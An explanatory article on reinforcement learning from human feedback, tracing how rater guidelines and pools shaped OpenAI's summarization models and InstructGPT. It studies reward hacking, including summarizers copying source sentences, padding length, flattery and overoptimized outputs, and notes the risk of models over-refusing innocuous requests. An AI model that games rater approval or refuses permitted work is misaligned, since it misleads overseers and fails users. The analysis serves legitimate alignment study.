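# Revising rater instructions and rater pools after AI models learn to exploit human approval

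## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it where they can recognize a good answer but cannot write a rule that scores one, as with tone, clarity or the usefulness of advice. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score that the first model is trained to raise. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method for training language models on human preferences.

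Raters compare the model's responses using guidelines, which are written instructions on what to reward, what to penalize and how to weigh one against the other. The model is trained on a prediction of what raters will approve of rather than on a direct measure of quality, so training strengthens any habit that wins approval, whether or not the approval is deserved. Developers who notice such a habit often revise the guidelines or change the pool of raters. What either change can achieve depends on how training uses the ratings.

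### One pair of answers, from rating to reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The rater prefers the answer that names Ramaphosa, who had succeeded Zuma in 2018.

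That choice becomes one line of training data containing the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, without the rater's reason. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and this comparison alone cannot show which of these features led the rater to choose it. The reward model, which learns to predict which output raters would prefer, has to infer that from a large number of comparisons.

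The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, a prediction that 73 raters in 100 would pick Ramaphosa. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the rater chose Ramaphosa, so the penalty is 0.31. If the rater had chosen Zuma, the penalty would have been 1.31 and the correction to the model would have been larger.

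The developer then trains the policy, which is the model it wants to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads most of these answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, while each of their main training runs went through a million summaries.

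To stop the policy from wandering into text that the reward model has never seen, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}$$

Here π is the probability that the policy now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and β is the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made the Ramaphosa answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23, and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.27.

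An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), tested training without the penalty, using an automatic scorer of positive sentiment in place of human raters. The policy ended up producing strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the scorer rated 99.97% positive. The penalty prevents that kind of collapse, but it measures only distance, so it penalizes only slightly an answer that is a little longer or more flattering than before but still close to ordinary writing. If training against a fixed reward model goes on too long, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimization.

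Developers can then send the new policy's outputs to raters and repeat the process. Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings online, while the policy trained. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting a batch of ratings and training.

### Guidelines, screening and calibration

The researchers in the Stiennon project wrote the rater guidelines themselves. They first compared many summaries, hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. The guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary, with essence, clarity and accuracy at the top and style at the bottom. The researchers told raters to give more weight to the qualities higher on the list, but warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback, so the written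 guidelines contained only part of what they learned.

Companies that buy ratings from a vendor settle the instructions with it after signing the contract. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in an online textbook on RLHF, describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In its example, a contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to throw out more of the data from the early weeks, when both sides are still working out what they want.

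Developers screen raters before giving them paid work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and describe the screening in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. They required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

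Onboarding teaches raters to judge as the researchers do. Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to work through a shared set of summary comparisons. For some comparisons, raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Those raters could ask questions in a chat room and at office hours, and the researchers continued to dismiss the weakest performers.

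Calibration questions, whose answers the developer or vendor already knows, continue the check on raters while they work. In the Ziegler project the vendor, Scale AI, had a small group of trusted raters judge a large set of samples and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into the real tasks and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Such questions help identify raters who are careless or have misread the task, but they are less effective when the trusted raters make the same mistake as everyone else, because the answer key then contains that mistake. Ziegler and colleagues also noted that the calibration samples, which all came from the original model, became distinguishable from the real tasks as the policy changed. A rater could therefore pass every calibration question and still have no practice with a fault that had only recently appeared.

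Stiennon and colleagues drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, so that they could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. They also repeated one fixed type of comparison in most batches to see whether raters' standards shifted over time.

### What an agreement rate measures

Researchers usually check a set of ratings by its agreement rate, which is how often two people pick the same output as best. In the Stiennon project, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues' training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and their held-out raters, who contributed no training data, did so 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between researchers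 and raters. Anthropic had selected its raters for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of options. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. Suppose two people share a real judgment on a fraction *k* of the questions and choose at random on the rest. With *n* options, their agreement rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. An agreement rate of 73% implies a *k* of 0.46 with two options and 0.64 with four.

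Correcting for chance agreement changes how the two OpenAI summary projects compare. Researchers in the Ziegler project agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 73% in the Stiennon project, but they were choosing among four summaries rather than two, so their *k* of 0.47 is practically the same. The projects differed much more in how often researchers agreed with raters. On Reddit summaries, the Ziegler paper's appendix reports 38% agreement between a researcher and a rater, a *k* of 0.17, while Stiennon and colleagues reached 77%, a *k* of 0.54. (The Ziegler paper's main text gives 46%, which is the appendix's figure for two raters. Even that would be a *k* of only 0.28.) The comparison is rough because agreement also depends on difficulty. Within the Stiennon project, it ranged from about 65% to about 85% depending on the rater and the pair.

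Statisticians usually correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for a weighted version, which counts large disagreements more heavily. That figure partly reflects their filtering, since they first kept only the three most similar judgments on each item and discarded items where even those three were far apart. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 with quality control. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found kappas of only 0.268 and 0.389 in two sets of preference data without such filtering, the higher one from HelpSteer2.

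When researchers in the Stiennon project discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. But agreement doesn't establish that raters are right, since two raters who fall for the same trick also agree.

### Exploits, and two kinds of error behind them

An exploit is a pattern in a model's output that raises raters' approval without raising the quality the developer wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the exploitation of errors in human judgment among the known objections to the method. An exploit requires no intention to deceive, because training makes a habit more common if the reward model scores it highly.

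Length is the easiest example to measure. A longer answer looks more thorough, so a policy can earn more reward by padding. Some of the gain may be deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the original. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models learned to write longer summaries, and that correcting for length cut the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model.

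A user who shares a weak business plan rates a flattering answer that praises the plan above one that points out the missing revenue. A confident tone can also sway raters who don't know the subject. The bare reply "Jacob Zuma" sounded more certain than the other answer, so a rater who knew nothing about South African politics and had no time to look it up might well have chosen it.

Models can exploit two kinds of rater error. An idiosyncrasy is a taste or mistake peculiar to one rater or a small group, such as a like or dislike of bullet points. These differences cancel out with enough raters. A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, such as favoring longer answers. Adding more of the same raters only reinforces this bias in the reward model.

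Stiennon and colleagues' data show both the benefit and the limit of averaging raters' judgments. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have reached 81% if the three had erred independently and equally often on every question. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could uneven difficulty and the researchers' own inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of shared errors from two RLHF datasets, in which raters' inconsistency leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been purely random, removing those raters should have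 left the averages roughly unchanged.

A bias can also be limited to part of the rater pool, the people whose judgments are used to train a reward model. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, more often called one answer slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train raters differently, though Translated's raters may also have had easier questions.

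### Three changes a developer can make

A developer who finds that raters prefer padded answers can write new guidelines with an instruction to mark padding down. This should help if raters notice the padding but had no reason to object to it. For example, when OpenAI's 2019 summarizers began copying whole sentences, the guidelines had no instruction to penalize copying.

Retraining aims to improve the judgment of the existing raters. They review padded answers alongside the researchers' verdicts until they can spot the padding unprompted. This suits raters who know the rule against padding but miss violations of it.

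The remaining option is to replace the raters or widen the pool. Adding similar raters will dilute individual quirks, but correcting a bias they share requires people who do not have it, such as specialists who can tell that the extra paragraphs add nothing.

Researchers can't easily tell from the ratings alone whether a change has worked. NVIDIA told raters to judge substance when it collected another dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). A language model sorted the raters' written reasons and found style in 5.9% of them and flattery-like factors in 1.4%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* takes this as a sign that the guidance worked, but a rater swayed by flattery is unlikely to write that down. Ratings collected before a change can also remain in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the ratings they had collected, including those from before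 they made their procedures stricter.

### How little companies publish

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found little about how the companies select and train raters. OpenAI described its InstructGPT raters in some detail but, according to Chalkidis, disclosed nothing more about raters for GPT-4 or later models. Lambert considers preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developers have released both all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

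Guidelines are even scarcer. Lambert notes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture based on the textbook, that outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Outsiders need both the guidelines and the ratings to check whether a trained model behaves the way its raters were told to favor. The detailed evidence therefore comes mostly from a few research papers published from 2019 to 2022, open datasets such as NVIDIA's, and information that has since emerged about commercial rating work.

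## OpenAI's summarizers that copied, 2019 to 2020

Two early OpenAI projects on summarization provide the fullest public record of a developer finding an exploit and then changing its guidelines and raters. In the 2019 project, the model learned to copy whole sentences from its source, and raters approved. For the 2020 project, OpenAI wrote longer guidelines and trained its raters much more closely, and the new models stopped copying wholesale. But OpenAI also changed the models, the data and the starting point of training, so the improvement can't be credited to the new guidelines and rater training alone.

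### What the policy learned from 60,000 ratings

Ziegler and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each task, raters working through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. The model being trained meanwhile produced two million summaries.

The guidelines were a few lines long. A good Reddit summary had to be useful, state "the important points of the text" accurately and make sense without the post. The only fault listed was a summary that "includes information that doesn't appear in the text". The news guidelines added a second, quotations that did not match the article word for word. Neither set mentioned copying, and a model that copies whole sentences can hardly commit either fault. The researchers also gave Scale AI about 100 comparisons they had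 judged themselves, so raters had examples as well as rules.

To measure copying, the researchers counted the sentences in each model's summaries that appeared word for word in the source. They also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for unsupported statements.

| Who or what wrote the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
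| GPT-2 before any ratings | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on 60,000 ratings | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The imitation model after 60,000 ratings | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The copying model's summary of one Reddit post, by a fan of the singer Emma Blackery, was four consecutive sentences from the post with one word missing. The model reproduced the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before it was trained on any ratings, so the model may not have learned to skip them from raters.

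Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, based on the majority vote of three raters on each of 1,024 pairs per dataset. They preferred an even cruder summary, just the first three sentences of the source, to the copying model's on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

### Why raters preferred the copies

Copying was the easiest way for GPT-2 to avoid false statements. The models that had learned from human-written summaries paraphrased, but they often swapped names or merged several sentences into one that was wrong. When the original GPT-2 happened to copy, its summary was accurate, so raters who followed the guidelines had good reason to pick it. The reward model learned to score copying highly, the policy copied more, and raters saw more copies. On this account, the raters' approval was at least partly deserved, because the copied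 summaries had the accuracy the researchers had asked for.

Raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Accuracy doesn't explain this, because the researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since they could quickly see that a summary copied its source but had to read the source carefully to check a paraphrase. OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), is blunter than the paper. It describes raters as wanting to work as fast as possible and gives their rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it". OpenAI inferred this rule from the raters' choices and did not report watching them work.

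But some of those human-written summaries were poor. The Emma Blackery fan summed up a long post as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and even a careful rater might have preferred four copied sentences to that.

In its second project, OpenAI discovered a less obvious problem with the news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, more carefully trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 respectively on a seven-point scale. Part of that gap came from length, since the copied openings were about 50% longer. The researchers suspected an error and checked 143 of the judgments, including 20 in which raters had scored the copied opening at least three points higher. Of the human-written summaries in those 20 cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.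 The news sites had probably written the summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged reasonably. Their finding doesn't rule out that the 2019 raters took shortcuts, but it weakens the evidence from news summaries, because careful raters might also have strongly preferred copied sentences to those particular human-written summaries.

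### A standard the raters shared

Agreement rates are better evidence that the 2019 raters shared a bias. On Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, but a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and chance agreement is 25%.

If raters had been aiming at the same target as the researchers and simply missing it more often, they should have agreed with researchers more than with each other, because a researcher's choice would have been the more reliable guide to the right answer. The chance-corrected share *k* from the previous section allows a rough prediction. Suppose everyone is looking for the same best summary, and each person misses it independently, at a rate typical of their group. Then *k* between the groups is the geometric mean of *k* within each:

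$$k_{\text{rater, researcher}} = \sqrt{k_{\text{rater, rater}} \times k_{\text{researcher, researcher}}}$$

For Reddit summaries, *k* is 0.28 between raters and 0.48 between researchers. The formula gives a *k* of 0.37 between raters and researchers, or about 53% agreement. The observed agreement was 38%, which is 15 points lower, and the margin of error is 5 points.

Another task in the same project serves as a control. Raters picked the most positive of four continuations of a passage from a book. Two raters agreed 38% of the time and two researchers 62%, so the formula predicts 47% between a rater and a researcher. The observed rate was 44%, well within the margin of error. These raters were even less consistent than the ones judging summaries, but they seem to have been looking for the same thing as the researchers. On Reddit summaries, by contrast, raters agreed with each other about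 something that the researchers did not value.

The agreement figures do not establish that the raters' preference was for copying. They come from 100 questions, all about summaries that GPT-2 wrote before any training on ratings, when it copied only about 4% of its sentences. Raters may have shared other preferences, such as for length or detail. The formula also treats all questions as equally hard, so its prediction would be too high if raters and researchers struggled with different ones.

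### How OpenAI changed the rating work

*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post on the second project, presents the new procedures as a response to the first project, in which raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered average. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through third-party sites and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. This removed the financial reason to rush, although raters still had to reach a minimum speed to be kept on.

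The timing of the rating work also changed. In 2019 raters had to return each answer within about 30 minutes, because their ratings fed into training while it ran. By the time the vendor identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers often noticed a drop in data quality only after a run had ended, and in a separate task they slept through a run in which a bug had reversed the reward. In 2020 they kept the reward model fixed during each run and sent raters large batches of comparisons between runs. They trained four generations of reward model, the first on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on nearly 65,000. In about 8,700 of the comparisons added for the last generation, both summaries came from the same policy, newly trained against the third generation, so raters could judge its latest behavior.

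Batches like these can correct behavior that earns a high score from the reward model but not from raters. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy very heavily against a third-generation reward model, it wrote misspelled complaints that ended in pleas such as "pls halp". Raters disliked these summaries, so training the next reward model on their ratings could have lowered the scores such summaries received. In 2019, by contrast, raters saw new copied summaries throughout training and kept choosing them. Removing that exploit required different judgments from raters as well as newer examples.

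The new guidelines replaced the short list of 2019 with the six ranked qualities described earlier. Raters also received a sample comparison and a glossary of Reddit slang. Separate instructions for scoring single summaries on a seven-point scale included worked examples and a rubric. Any statement the post did not support, however minor, capped the accuracy score at 5. A summary that left out one important piece of information got about 4 for coverage.

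The published excerpt still contains no rule against copying, and one of its six qualities, matching the style of the original post, slightly favors it. But a summary made of copied sentences can be fully accurate and leave out the main point, and the new guidelines gave raters a reason to reject such a summary. In one published example, a 20-year-old forgot to give her boss her schedule from a second job and wants to know how to make amends. The first two sentences of her post give only her age, her boss's age and the fact that she has two jobs. Used as a summary, those sentences scored 7 for accuracy, 4 for coverage and 3 overall.

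During their paid practice, new raters saw the researchers' reasons for some choices. Those reasons probably mattered more here than in most cases, because a rater told only that a copied summary lost might blame its grammar or length and miss what it left out.

In the real work, raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues found that these notes, which they call "naive interpretations", revealed ambiguities a rater might have missed after reading the post, because someone who knows the story fills in gaps without noticing. The procedure also makes the suspected 2019 shortcut harder to use, since a rater cannot spot a copied sentence before seeing the source.

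Raters then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Researchers sometimes judged the same pairs and calculated the minimum confidence at which each rater agreed with them 80% of the time. In addition to the calibration pool and office hours described earlier, the researchers discussed disagreements with individual raters on video calls.

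To catch drift in raters' standards, the researchers repeatedly had them compare human-written summaries with summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones. The share of choices that went to each type stayed roughly constant throughout the project. This kind of check can detect a change in raters' taste, but not a bias they had from the start.

### What the new ratings rewarded

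Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). In a reversal of the 2019 pattern, raters also agreed more often with researchers (78%) than with each other (69%) on summaries from the smaller imitation model. With only two options, the earlier formula predicts that a rater and a researcher would agree about 71% of the time. The actual figure was higher, perhaps partly by chance, but a taste peculiar to the raters would have lowered it below the prediction, as it did in 2019.

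Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well copying alone predicted people's choices. For each pair from that same model, they noted which summary shared more of its two-word sequences with the post, in the same order. Raters picked that summary 58% of the time and researchers picked it 62% of the time. By this measure, raters no longer favored copying more than the researchers did.

Raters and researchers could still share a bias. Both slightly favored longer summaries, with raters choosing the longer one 54% of the time and researchers about 56%. The policy amplified this small preference, and OpenAI reported that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". The reward model had exaggerated the raters' preference for length. When people improved a summary and made it shorter, other raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher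 only about 65% of the time. When the edits made a summary longer, the raters and the reward model both favored the new version about 89% of the time.

The researchers also tried to improve the reward model by leaving out raters with low agreement rates, which did not help. Leaving out low-confidence judgments made the model less accurate. One would expect these results if the remaining errors were mostly idiosyncrasies, which largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, so that losing data hurts more than removing noise helps. The results also cast some doubt on how much OpenAI gained by firing its weakest raters. But the researchers measured accuracy against other judgments from the same pool, so if most raters shared a bias, a reward model that had learned it would have scored better on this test.

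### How much of the gain came from the raters

One of the models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 ratings in 2019 had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences, compared with 71% for the copying model, although both had the same guidelines and rating vendor. In 2020 every policy started from an imitation model. Since the penalty for drifting keeps a policy close to its starting point, this change alone could account for most of the drop in copying.

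It would not have changed what raters liked. Given summaries from both models, the 2019 raters preferred the copying model's for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Training on their ratings also roughly doubled the imitation model's copying, from 3% to 6% on Reddit and from 16% to 30% on news. The imitation model copied less because it had started from a lower level, and a developer who looked only at how much it copied would have missed that the ratings still favored copying.

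The models were larger in 2020, too, at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Before training on ratings, about 49% of the two-word sequences in each model's summaries also appeared in the Reddit post. Afterward, the figure was 53% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger one. Both learned from the same comparisons, so the raters cannot explain that difference. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the Reddit work, also found that quality rose with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

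OpenAI also made the task less favorable to copying. It dropped news from training, including the dataset on which 98% of sentences had been copies, mainly because copying the start of an article works so well there. On Reddit it shortened the summaries from between 55 and 75 tokens (words and word fragments) in 2019 to a maximum of 48, which left little room for copied sentences to cover a whole story. The larger reward model scored human-written summaries above the first two sentences of a post 74% of the time, but above the first three only 56% of the time. Copying might therefore have still scored well under a longer limit.

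In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *On learning to summarize*. The people who judged the final models appeared to be the same people whose ratings had trained them, and a model fitted to certain people's choices will please those people more than a model that was not. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same warning about their own results. The objection is weaker for the second project, because raters agreed with researchers on 73% of the comparisons behind its main result, as often as they agreed with each other. Commenters on the post asked whether better ratings or larger models had made the difference, and one guessed that both had.

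The best evidence that rating itself improved comes from summaries made by copying the opening sentences of a Reddit post, because these don't depend on which model OpenAI was training. In 2019 raters preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did badly on Reddit. In the three examples they printed, the first two sentences scored 3, 1 and 2 out of 7 overall, while the human-written summaries scored 6, 6 and 7.

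Even here, the conditions differed. OpenAI had removed human-written summaries of fewer than 24 tokens, which would have excluded the one about Emma Blackery, and raters were scoring two copied sentences instead of three. But better human-written summaries cannot explain the copies' low scores on an absolute scale. The new raters had learned to see what was wrong with the copies. It is impossible to tell whether they learned this from the longer guidelines or from the practice and feedback, because OpenAI introduced both together, with a largely new group of people.

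## InstructGPT and the ranking of truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness

After the summarization projects, OpenAI gave its raters a broader job. InstructGPT had to handle whatever people typed, from requests for rap lyrics to questions about a news article. Ouyang and colleagues wanted its answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and they told raters which quality to put first when these conflicted. That part of their paper is easy to misunderstand.

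Raters put helpfulness first when they judged InstructGPT's training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues reproduced the evaluation guidelines at length but mentioned the priorities used for training only in passing, so a reader can wrongly conclude that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on ratings that put truthfulness before helpfulness.

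### What the paper tested

Ouyang and colleagues never trained a model on ratings made under the second ordering, so their results can't show what it would have changed. They say they revised the instructions as they gave raters feedback and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure, and that they also fixed confusing or inconsistent passages. They don't present the switch in ordering as a response to an exploit.

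InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the model it was built from, even though its raters had put helpfulness first. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

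Raters may have marked down invented details as unhelpful, which would explain part of the gain. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts before using any rankings, and that stage could also have reduced fabrication. The finished model still made up facts, gave "long hedging answers to simple questions" and sometimes accepted false premises.

In the final evaluations, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and held-out raters gave similar results. A model trained under one ordering therefore did well under the other. The two orderings probably pick the same winner in most comparisons, because the better answer is often both more helpful and more accurate. They differ only when each answer is better on a different quality.

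### The evaluation guidelines

Under the evaluation guidelines, a helpful output followed the user's intention and helped solve the task. It used clear language, answered the question the user had meant to ask, and avoided rambling. If the request was too confusing to follow, the model was supposed to ask for clarification.

OpenAI defined a truthful output as one that contained accurate information and did not mislead. In one of its examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should reject the premise, so a reply that the reason is "not totally clear" is not truthful.

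A harmless output did not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI counted bad real-world advice as harmful, so a false statement about medicine could violate both the truthfulness and harmlessness criteria.

For most tasks, raters were to prefer the more truthful and harmless output to the more helpful one. The more helpful output could still win if it met all three of these conditions:

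- It was much more helpful than the other output.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Sometimes two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Raters then had to decide which was more likely to harm the people the task would affect in the real world and rank it lower. If the task did not make this clear, they marked a tie. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It acknowledged that these trade-offs could be difficult and told raters to use their best judgment.

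### One medical question under both orderings

Suppose a user has a toothache, cannot see a dentist until Monday and asks what to take. One answer is warm and well organized. It explains how to space out doses of paracetamol, suggests a cold compress and lists the symptoms that need urgent care. But it gives the adult daily limit as twelve 500 mg tablets, when the usual limit is eight. Another answer gives only the correct limit.

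A rater who puts helpfulness first could reasonably choose the fuller answer, even after noticing the mistake, because it addresses more of the user's problem. The training data would then record the fuller answer as preferred and the plain one as rejected.

A rater using the evaluation guidelines would start by favoring the plain answer and then check whether the exception applies. The fuller answer meets the first condition because it is much more helpful. Whether it meets the second is debatable, because only one number is wrong but that number could lead to an overdose. It fails the third because this is medical advice, so the rater would prefer the plain answer. If OpenAI had used this judgment for training, the preferred and rejected answers would have been reversed.

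The swap also changes how much the example affects the reward model, because an unexpected choice produces a larger correction. If the reward model scores the fuller answer one point higher, a rater who picks the plain answer shifts the score gap almost three times as much as one who picks the fuller answer.

One judgment can affect many such pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair in the ranking. Nine answers produce 36 pairs, so moving the fuller answer from first place to last would reverse eight of them.

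The ordering matters less when little is at stake. Suppose a user asks how to care for a houseplant. One answer is detailed and useful but contains a small mistake about the plant's origin, and the other is a single correct sentence about watering. The detailed answer meets all three conditions, so it wins under either ordering. Only 3.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts asked for advice of any kind, so the high-stakes rule probably decided few comparisons.

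### When raters miss the error

The evaluation ordering reverses the toothache result only if the rater notices that twelve tablets is too many. A rater who doesn't notice will think both answers are truthful and harmless and choose the more helpful one, which rewards the error even though the rater followed the guidelines correctly.

A simple model shows how many raters need to notice. Let *d* be the share who spot the wrong dose and therefore choose the plain answer, while the rest choose the fuller one. If the reward model fits those choices perfectly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives this gap between the scores:

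$$r_{\text{fuller}} - r_{\text{plain}} = \log \frac{1-d}{d}$$

If 90% of raters notice the error, the gap is −2.2 and the correct answer scores higher. If only 30% notice, the gap is +0.85 and the dangerous answer still scores higher. Putting truth first lowers the dangerous answer's score in both cases, but the correct answer scores higher only if more than half the raters notice the error.

Training can then make the policy almost certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. In theory, a fully optimized policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by *e* raised to the reward gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. With a gap of 0.85 and the 2020 summarization project's β of 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of more than 20 million. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, and a reward model also draws on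 ratings of other answers. Even so, the policy would not keep giving the correct answer 30% of the time just because 30% of raters caught the error.

Raters can detect made-up information most easily when they have the evidence in front of them. In summarization, they can compare each statement with the source, and Ouyang and colleagues measured the fall in made-up information from 41% to 21% on this kind of task. The toothache question requires outside knowledge, so that result is weaker evidence about how well raters would catch a false dose.

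Developers can help raters catch errors by giving them time and tools to check facts. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 guidelines let raters use a public search engine to verify answers and required them to justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. But searching was optional, and a rater is most likely to search when something already looks wrong.

### Why OpenAI was cautious about putting truth first

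Ouyang and colleagues wanted to explore training that sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, particularly by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. They worried that models could "over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions".

On a medical question, raters following the evaluation guidelines could prefer a bare refusal to a useful answer that contains a small error. The refusal contains no false statement or bad advice, and the high-stakes rule removes the exception for helpfulness. A policy trained on many such judgments could exploit the new ordering by learning that refusing is safe, much as OpenAI's 2019 summarizer learned that copying was safe.

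Their other concern was that risk depends on the application. A novelist might want a character to give terrible medical advice, while a clinic would want its chatbot to refuse many questions. A reward model trained under one ordering applies much the same trade-off to both. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers would probably need to configure what a model refuses when they use it, rather than have that fixed in training.

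Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to rate AI output, offers clients a template, *Example RLHF guidelines*, that also puts helpfulness first. Raters rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", with no exception for high-stakes subjects. Applied strictly, the template would favor the fuller toothache answer.

But Mercor's template also has raters write prompts in their own area of expertise and explain any trade-offs in their rankings. A dentist would be much more likely to notice the wrong dose, and might decide that an answer recommending an overdose does not help the user at all. That would fit Mercor's definition of helpfulness, which requires an output to help solve the rater's task. So an expert told to put helpfulness first could produce a better label than a nonexpert told to put truthfulness first.

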